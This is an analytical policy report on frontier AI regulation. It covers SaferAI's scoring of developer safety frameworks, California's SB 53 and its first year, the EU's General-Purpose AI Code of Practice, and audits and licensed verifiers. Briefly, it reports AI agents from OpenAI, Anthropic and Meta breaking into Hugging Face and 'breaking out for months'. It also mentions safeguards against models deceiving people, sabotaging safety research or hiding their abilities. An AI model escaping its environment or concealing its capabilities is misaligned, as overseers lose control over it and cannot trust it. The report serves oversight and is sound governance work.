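### What the published frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Each framework got between 0% (no mention) and 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them all.

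The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best provisions of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
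| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (thresholds and acceptable risk) | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

These figures are a poor guide to how safe each company is. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and they scored only what companies had written. A careful company therefore scores badly if its framework is terse, and a company with a good framework scores well even if it doesn't follow it. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, but another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped write the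 framework of G42, which came third.

The scores can't show what SB 53 has achieved either, because the study covers frameworks from before the act took effect. They are more useful as a baseline for scoring the same companies again, say in 2027. Higher scores then would be consistent with the law working, though companies could also improve the wording of their frameworks without changing what they do.

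In the study, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for big decisions such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company relaxed its precautions, the others could follow without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, but the Attorney General must be able to tell in order to enforce SB 53.

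In the earlier example, a model suddenly becomes able to run laboratory work by itself. A developer that writes its own plan will catch such a danger only if it looks for dangers it hasn't already listed. In the study, nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on committing to do so, and the other three scored no more than 10%. None of California's ten topics directly covers this search.

### How developers have revised their promises

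xAI published a version of its framework in February 2025 and another in August. In the first, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the second, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" became "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues also report that an earlier draft contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results in cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes, and its scores fell. A company may have good reasons to drop a badly set threshold, but outsiders can't tell if it doesn't explain itself.

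Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not good enough, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the change, and Stelling and colleagues cite this explanation as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly. Their 34% score is for the earlier version, so it does not reflect the change.

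SB 53 now requires every large developer to give reasons for changing its framework, as Anthropic did. This requirement would have helped outsiders judge xAI's changes, but it would not have stopped either company from making them. A developer can withdraw its most important promise and still comply with the act by publishing the new text and a justification.

It is also unclear which document the duty covers. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If only the compliance document counts as the company's framework under the act, the company could weaken the fuller policy without any legal duty to justify the change. The state also couldn't enforce the policy's more ambitious promises as a framework, although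 the ban on misleading statements about risk might still apply to them. Keeping two documents is a sensible way to limit liability, and other developers have the same reason to do it.

### The first year under SB 53

The first prominent allegation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

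OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, which said that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant that all along, but it wrote an unclear promise and then clarified it in its own favour when it released the model. Under a rule written by an agency, OpenAI could have argued for the same reading, but someone else would have decided before release whether to accept it.

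In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. It adds that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because its agents had been breaking out for months before the hack. Because OpenAI writes its own framework, it can respond without waiting for the legislature, but it also decides how much to change.

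California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI is accused of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance.

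The accusation of deception resembles a claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Public nuisance is a much older legal idea, and the state can use it without showing that the developer broke a promise. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer that promises little in its framework can still be sued. But a nuisance claim brings back the uncertainty that a written framework was supposed to reduce, because the developer learns what the law required only when a court decides.

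Reviews of the first year favour the approach but are cautious about its results. Singer and colleagues describe it as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. But the Carnegie study treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and warns that early choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also says that the state needs to strengthen the system for evaluating developers' claims.

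Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Events in 2026 fit that description fairly well, as a watchdog made the allegation in February and OpenAI itself disclosed the July hack. California's own evidence will begin with the anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers that the act requires from January 2027.

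### Setting minimum content

An agency could remedy this by specifying some of what every framework must contain. If it required some outside testing, both developers in the example above would have to commit to it, and the more cautious one would no longer carry all the legal risk. California has given no agency this power, but New York's oversight office might be able to use its rule-making power this way.

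The scores are a rough guide to where such a minimum should start. A framework combining the best existing governance provisions would score 75% in that category, so the industry already knows how to write good provisions, but most companies haven't adopted them. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies had nothing on internal audit. An agency could require every framework to name the person who decides on a release, the people who can overrule that decision and the body that checks compliance. A nuclear operator or a bank would recognise these requirements, and they are unlikely to go out of date with the next model.

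Risk analysis is less ready. Even its best provisions reach only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the methods may not exist yet. A required number for acceptable risk would give false precision, because companies would be guessing whether they met it. For now, an agency could require each developer to choose and explain its own measurable thresholds, which would at least rule out using words like "severe" alone.

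The combined scores probably overstate what is practical. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company with weaker models can promise strict precautions it may never have to take. Developers might also copy the required text and stop thinking, as some American offshore oil operators did with their safety programmes. An agency would need staff who could spot such copying. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie study, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI, so the state is competing with developers for the same experts.

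Some developers now support stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, said the act should go further. An expert quoted in Fortune thought stricter rules might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. This is less of a concern for rules about what a framework must contain than for most rules, because small developers don't need to have a framework.

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. It was one of several AI bills introduced that day, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) lists independent oversight of frontier developers among their aims. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been, but expects its technical problems to need fixing.

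### Making promises harder to weaken

A legislature could also require developers to give their reasons before a change takes effect. A developer that wanted to loosen a commitment would publish the new text 30 days before it took effect, with every change marked. Any model already in testing would stay under the old text. Improvements could take effect at once, so the company could still adopt a better test in March. Clarifications like OpenAI's would count as changes. A court could read any remaining ambiguity against the developer that wrote the text, as courts often do with insurance policies.

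Someone would have to decide whether a change loosens the framework. For example, replacing a two-week test by outside experts with a longer automated one could tighten or loosen it. The simplest rule is probably to apply the notice period whenever a company removes or qualifies an existing commitment, and to let an official waive it in urgent cases.

A larger drawback is that companies will promise less if promises are hard to withdraw. Anthropic might never have committed to pausing if the law had made that commitment permanent. This is a good reason for the law to delay changes by weeks rather than forbid them, and to set minimum content for each framework so that a company can't avoid the rule by promising almost nothing.

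### Comparing developers

The easiest remedy is for a state agency to publish a table quoting what each developer has promised on each of the ten topics. If one company commits to yearly outside audits, its competitors can't easily say that such audits are impractical. Stelling and colleagues report research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

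A company could raise its framework's rating by making firm promises it doesn't intend to keep, and a rater who reads only the framework would not notice. SB 53 makes this riskier because a false promise in a framework can lead to a penalty. The threat of enforcement also discourages developers from making precise promises. Public ratings give them a reason to do so anyway, but will have little effect on a company whose customers and staff don't care about its rating.

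## Offering a recognised way to comply

Under California's SB 53, each developer decides how much to promise in its safety framework and may learn only in court whether it promised enough. The European Union also imposes short, general duties, but it offers developers a recognised route, a published way of complying that the regulator has said it will accept. A developer can take that route or comply another way. For general-purpose models, the route is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

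### Short duties and a long code

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market. A provider must document the model for regulators, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), the code's Transparency chapter covers the first two duties with a standard form. The Copyright chapter covers the third. For example, it commits companies to keep their web crawlers away from pirate sites. Every provider must use the Commission's template for the training data summary, whether or not it follows the code.

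Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and give the model and its physical infrastructure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

These duties fit on a page and leave out a lot of detail. A developer can't tell from the word "adequate" which thieves it has to be able to stop. The forty-page Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) answers many such questions. On theft, it tells developers to plan for at least two kinds of attacker: a disloyal insider, and an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

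### What a developer gains by following the code

A company that signs the code can use its adherence to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission says it will then focus on checking whether the company keeps to the code. Latham & Watkins add that the AI Office will take commitments under the code into account when setting fines, and that the company's records may help it defend civil claims.

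However, the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a developer that followed every measure had broken the act.

A European harmonised standard would give a developer more protection. Europe's official standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the duties it covers. This presumption of conformity leaves the authorities with the burden of proving otherwise, as the Commission explains.

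Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer tested its model too lightly. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the AI Office would have to prove that the tests fell short of the law. If the developer had followed the code instead, it would have good evidence in its favour but no legal presumption that it had complied.

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. The standards bodies are writing standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and adopted one on quality management in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system* (2026). The think tank interface describes the code as a way to bridge this gap, because a standard can take years to write and the code took eleven months.

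Under Article 55, a company that chooses not to follow the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects the company to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the code's. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

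### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

The chapter mixes prescriptive measures with others that let the developer choose how to achieve a required result. One of the prescriptive measures requires the developer to give the AI Office "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs" from each relevant evaluation. One of the others requires safety measures to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

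| Step | Type | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Management-based, with prescriptive deadlines | Ready at least two weeks before release; AI Office sees it unredacted within five business days | The processes it describes |
| Identifying risks | Mixed | Four risks that every developer must consider | Which other risks to add; how many scenarios to write |
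| Analysing risks | Mostly open | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Which tests to run, if they are state of the art |
| Deciding whether risk is acceptable | Mostly open | Measurable risk tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Safety measures | Open | No particular technique | The techniques |
| Security measures | Prescriptive, with alternatives allowed | Listed controls, such as encryption with at least 256-bit security | Other controls that achieve the same objective |
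| Model report | Mostly prescriptive | Contents, deadlines and samples | The argument that the risk is acceptable |

The developer first writes a safety framework, as in California, but the code specifies more of its content. In the framework, the developer must estimate when it will have a model riskier than any it has built so far, and give its reasons. At least once a year, the developer must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must also log what changed in each update and why.

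**Identifying risks.** Every developer must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also look for other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm. Most of the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI scored included no commitment to look for other risks.

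**Analysing risks.** The developer then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. For example, if a criminal group could connect the model to laboratory-planning software, the testers should do so too. They must also run open-ended tests, which may reveal abilities that nobody expected.

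The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. SB 53 doesn't require outside testing.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer defines tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. In a hypothetical set of tiers for biological weapons, a first-tier model can explain published methods, a second-tier model can guide a novice through one difficult laboratory step, and a third-tier model can guide a novice through the whole process. The developer needs a measurable test for each tier and must say in general terms which safeguards each tier requires.

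The company also has to leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get past safeguards. For example, it might treat a model that scores just below the third tier as a third-tier model. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

The code doesn't set a maximum level of risk. Two developers could set their third tiers at different levels and both comply, provided each could justify its choice. But a company can no longer call a risk "severe" without further explanation, as many did in their voluntary frameworks.

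**Safety measures.** The chapter gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data, monitoring what users ask and opening access in stages, but makes none of them compulsory. This closely matches Schuett and colleagues' advice to keep duties about misuse general. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of their paper, was one of the code's vice-chairs.

Good practice in computer security is more settled, so the code lists specific controls. A developer must, for example, keep a register of every device that stores the model's weights and check at least every six months who has access to them. A developer whose systems work differently can replace most controls if it explains how the replacement achieves the same objective. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

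By the time of release, the developer must give the AI Office a model report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and lists the conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to the British safety case for oil platforms, except that the developer only has to submit the report and doesn't need the regulator to accept it. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides a shorter one in the meantime.

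The chapter also covers incident reporting and the company's internal organisation. A company must clearly assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk. It can arrange this as it likes, but the chapter includes a small recognised route of its own, under which a company that follows a stated model is presumed to have done enough. In that model, a board committee oversees the risk, and at least one executive who monitors it has no responsibility for research or products. Many of the voluntary frameworks did not promise such an executive.

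### How the code was drafted

The AI Office started the process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to write the text. The European Commission says more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments sent over 1,600 written submissions. The experts also drew on 40 workshops and published three drafts before the final version.

The act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the European Parliament's research service noted that this deadline was missed (EPRS, 2025). Developers saw the final text about three weeks before they had to comply with the act on 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the code on 1 August.

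Article 56 of the EU AI Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the experts did not have an adequate code ready by 2 August 2025. This gave developers a reason to help with the code, which they could influence, rather than let it fail and risk detailed rules from the Commission.

### Who signed and who refused

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

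Meta had already refused to sign the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025).

Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty has some basis, because words such as "appropriate" appear throughout the Safety and Security chapter and following the code doesn't conclusively prove compliance. But a company that refuses the code has only Article 55 to follow, which is even vaguer. Whether the complaint about scope is justified depends on how one reads the act. Article 55 doesn't mention board committees or random samples, but it does require providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and these are plausible ways of doing so. The Commission maintains that the code creates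 no new obligations.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reports that it called other parts of the act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and objected to the copyright provisions as overreach. The company must therefore show by other means that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright.

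The European Commission's list of signatories has since shrunk from the 28 companies and other organisations, plus xAI, that it included in April 2026. By 9 September, the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI. Eight little-known names had gone and AI Studio Delta had joined. The eight may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, or they may not have been model providers.

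The shorter list matters little for catastrophic risk because the leading American developers are still on it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all committed to the safety chapter. As of September, Meta still had not, nor had DeepSeek or any other leading Chinese developer.

It is much harder to find out whether signatories follow the code. They send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission also promised not to fault signatories for gaps during the first year if they were still putting the measures in place. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines began, so there has been little time for enforcement to show whether they comply.

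### Safe harbours in American law

The code affects how a regulator treats a developer. In the United States, a safe harbour law usually limits a company's liability when it is sued, provided it followed a named standard. Without such a law, a company that follows a standard can still lose a negligence case.

Ohio's Data Protection Act, enacted in 2018, is a well-known example. If hackers steal personal data from a business, the victims may claim that its security was unreasonably weak. The business has a complete defence to such a claim if it had a written security programme, followed it, and can show that the programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The Act doesn't require businesses to follow a framework, but those that don't cannot use the defence. When a framework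 is revised, businesses have a year to conform to the new version.

Texas has used a narrower version for AI since January 2026. A company that discovers its own violation of the state's AI law through an internal review has a defence if it otherwise substantially complies with NIST's framework for AI risk or a similar one.

The Ohio defence is weaker than a presumption of conformity in one way, because the business has to prove that it followed a recognised framework and that its security programme suited its size and activities. It is stronger in another way, because the authorities can rebut a presumption of conformity, but an Ohio business that proves its defence wins even if a further precaution would have prevented the theft.

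A safe harbour is risky when the standard is incomplete. Suppose a developer could run an extra test that costs 10 units and reduces the expected harm from its model from 100 to 85. Without a safe harbour, the test also lowers the developer's chance of being liable from 50% to 40%. Its expected damages fall from 50 to 34, a saving of 16 that exceeds the test's cost, so it runs the test. Suppose instead that a safe harbour blocks all claims against developers that follow a standard, and the standard omits this test. The developer would save nothing by running the test, so it doesn't, and other people bear 15 more units of expected harm.

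Ohio can tolerate such gaps because thousands of companies face similar attacks and security experts learn from each breach. Standards for catastrophic risk from frontier models are new, and nobody wants to discover a gap through a catastrophe. The code's weaker protection suits that situation better because it gives a developer a reason to follow the measures but leaves the Commission and the courts free to act if the measures prove inadequate.

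### What the optional route achieves

The main benefit is that developers know more about what the regulator expects. In interface's view, the code "reveals how the Commission will likely interpret the Act's requirements". A developer's lawyers no longer have to guess whether security against a €1 million attack is enough to start with, or whether the AI Office will want to see raw test results.

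The code also saves companies work. The experts researched the measures once, so companies don't each have to do it themselves, which is the advantage Kaplow attributes to rules. Smaller firms can submit less detailed reports. A developer can skip the outside evaluation for a minor variant of a model it has already assessed if the variant scores no higher on relevant tests and nothing else suggests more risk.

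These savings come without the main disadvantage of a rule, because a developer with an unusual model can decline to follow the code. American reactor developers had no such option under Part 50. The EU can also revise the details in the code without amending the four duties in the AI Act.

### Whether the code is really optional

Several critics think companies have little choice about signing. The law firm William Fry called the code "something far closer to a baseline for proving compliance" in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

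The gap analysis is the best evidence for this view, because a company that rejects the code still has to measure itself against it. Latham & Watkins think the AI Office may in practice hold such companies to comparable standards. William Fry warned of a two-tier system in which only signatories had a year of leniency. That concern no longer applies, and it was probably overstated, since the Commission could not fine anyone during that year.

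Some pressure to sign is hard to avoid. Any regulator that describes one adequate method will compare other methods with it, and can reasonably ask a company that wants to do something different to explain why. In a July 2026 amendment, the EU also gave up the power that would have done most to make the code compulsory (Council of the EU, 2026). The original act had let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have ruled out every alternative.

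How the AI Office treats Meta and xAI will determine whether companies have a real alternative to the code. If it accepts a method that differs from the code's, it should publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed. Other companies would then know they could decline the code and comply in a different way.

### Whether developers had too much influence

Developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. They had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, while most other participants relied on written comments and large online meetings where few people could speak. The chairs must keep drafting details confidential until July 2030, so outsiders can't easily trace which company obtained which change.

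Consulting developers closely made sense because they know the technology best and are the only ones who have to follow the code. The experts drafted the code and didn't need the companies' agreement to any particular measure. This is a stronger safeguard than Europe's standards bodies offer, since those bodies work by consensus and often draw many of their experts from industry.

The companies' greater influence came from their freedom not to sign. A code that most leading developers rejected would have achieved little, so the drafters could not go far beyond what those developers would accept. The Commission's power to impose common rules limited this influence but did not remove it.

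Now that the code is finished, the developers that signed it help apply it consistently through a task force chaired by the AI Office. The task force first met on 30 January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Regular meetings can settle practical questions quickly, but they could also lead officials to adopt the companies' view of what is reasonable, as British bank supervisors did before 2008. Publishing the task force's conclusions would let independent researchers challenge them.

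### Whether the code fixes today's methods

A detailed code can go out of date, just as a detailed statute can. The Safety and Security chapter reduces this risk by naming few testing methods and requiring evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most developers already do. When researchers find a better way to test for biological risk, signatories should have to adopt it even if the text hasn't changed.

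This flexibility reduces the certainty that the code was supposed to provide. A developer can count five random samples, but it can't be sure the AI Office will agree that its evaluation methods are at the forefront. The code is therefore clearest about documents, deadlines and computer security, and least clear about which tests are good enough and how much risk is acceptable. A more precise text would probably have been worse, because so little is settled about either question.

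The specific measures will still need revision. The Commission will invite signatories to sign each updated version, but they can decline. They should readily accept an update that only clarifies the text. Several might reject one that requires longer outside testing, particularly if a competitor has already refused. The Commission could respond by finding the old version inadequate, so that companies could no longer rely on it to demonstrate compliance. It would then have to be confident that it could judge each developer's own methods without the code.

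## Checking that a developer has complied

Deadlines are easy to check. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, so an official mainly needs to know when the developer learned of it and when the report arrived. A duty to have "adequate" security is harder to check, because the official has to find out what the developer did and then decide whether it was enough. The drafters of a prescriptive rule make that second decision in advance, but a flexible duty leaves it to the official, who therefore needs more expertise and more access to the company. British bank supervisors before 2008 had flexible duties to enforce but seldom used them to challenge a bank's business.

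Weak checking also makes penalties less of a deterrent. Suppose a company gains G by breaking a promise and pays a fine of F if the authorities find out, which happens with probability p. The fine deters the company only if its expected loss, p × F, is greater than G, which means p must be greater than G ÷ F. For example, a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could release a model two weeks early by skipping a test it promised in its framework. If the head start is worth $50 million, the maximum fines compare as follows.

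| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Maximum in this example | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million | Even certainty is not enough |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | $100 million if the violation lasts 100 days | 50% |
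| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | About $600 million | About 8% |

Real cases would be less clear-cut. One release might break several promises, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. A company may also fear bad publicity, or a nuisance suit like the one California brought against OpenAI, more than the fine. But the state fines are too small next to the value of a major release to do much by themselves. Tying fines to turnover, as the EU does, would fix this. The FRONTIER Act would also let the US Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which a rich company would probably take more seriously than a $1 million fine.

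### Questions from the EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to compel answers from developers of general-purpose models. It can still begin with talks, known as "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff ask a company how it meets a duty. If the talks leave doubts, the AI Office can formally demand documents and information. A company that responds to a formal demand with false or incomplete information can be fined for that alone.

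The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and this access can include the source code. If the Office finds a serious problem, the European Commission can require the developer to fix it, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can also fine the developer, after giving the company a chance to respond to its preliminary findings.

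Public money funds the AI Office's compliance checks, and a developer can't choose a more lenient regulator. But the developer does choose the outside evaluators that the code of practice calls for, so some of the AI Office's evidence comes through people the developer selected.

Starting with questions works well when duties are vague, because a company can learn what the AI Office considers "adequate" before it faces a fine. But this depends on officials knowing what to ask, and they may become reluctant to punish a company after months of cooperative talks. Other developers also learn nothing from those talks unless the Commission publishes its conclusions.

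### Annual audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act also includes an annual audit, and the July text of the bill, which Trahan's office published, explains how the audit would work.

The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier-model safety. It gets access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, including the full text of anything the developer published with redactions, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

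The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own safety framework, and describes any material departures from it. The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

A report that finds a breach does not itself trigger a penalty. The Attorney General could sue over the breach, but would have only the redacted copy supplied by the company being sued. The bill would be better if it gave the Attorney General the full report.

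Audits are good at finding unintended failures. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous material) relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, but an auditor who compared the safeguards Anthropic described with the ones running might have.

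### Whether the framework is good enough

A developer can pass such an audit with a poor framework. In the earlier example of two companies, the auditor would fault the company that cut short the outside testing it had promised and pass the company that had promised almost nothing.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate compliance document contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor using only that document would have very little to check about internal use.

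Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) separates two questions in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law. "Compliance assurance" means checking whether a developer follows its published framework, and "adequacy assurance" means checking whether that framework meets federal minimum standards. ARI regards compliance as a technical matter that the government can delegate, but adequacy as a policy judgement that it should never delegate.

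Even checking compliance can require judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined whether Anthropic's models might soon automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Even with extensive access to private data, METR could not say definitively whether they had. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty whenever a framework's thresholds are imprecise, as most are.

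### Licensed verifiers

Under the bill, licensed private bodies decide whether a developer has done enough. The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail to deliver the outcomes. The legislature can then write a general law without leaving the details to the companies it covers.

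Under the FRONTIER Act, independent verifiers would assess only the very large developers. They could recommend changes but not impose them, so they would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. The process would work like this:

1. A would-be verifier sends the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a plan describing its tests, how it will keep them up to date and how it will have developers correct problems. The Under Secretary grants a licence only if the plan is adequate and the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
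2. The developer hires a verifier from those with a licence.
3. The verifier examines unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be narrowly tailored, and the verifier has to report any material limit on what it could see.
4. At least every six months, the verifier sends its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company can't edit it first.
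5. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended fixes. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the Under Secretary receives its opinion.
6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model.

Breaking a suspension order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill is much weaker when a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate but the danger isn't imminent. Its section on verifiers sets fines for developers that fail to hire a verifier, refuse it access or don't respond to its report, but not for those that respond by declining to make the recommended fix. The Under Secretary's regulations may make some corrective action compulsory,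 but the bill doesn't specify when.

Verifiers have a reason to point out problems, because the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. This would help keep the checks current, because the details are in each verifier's plan, which can change without an act of Congress.

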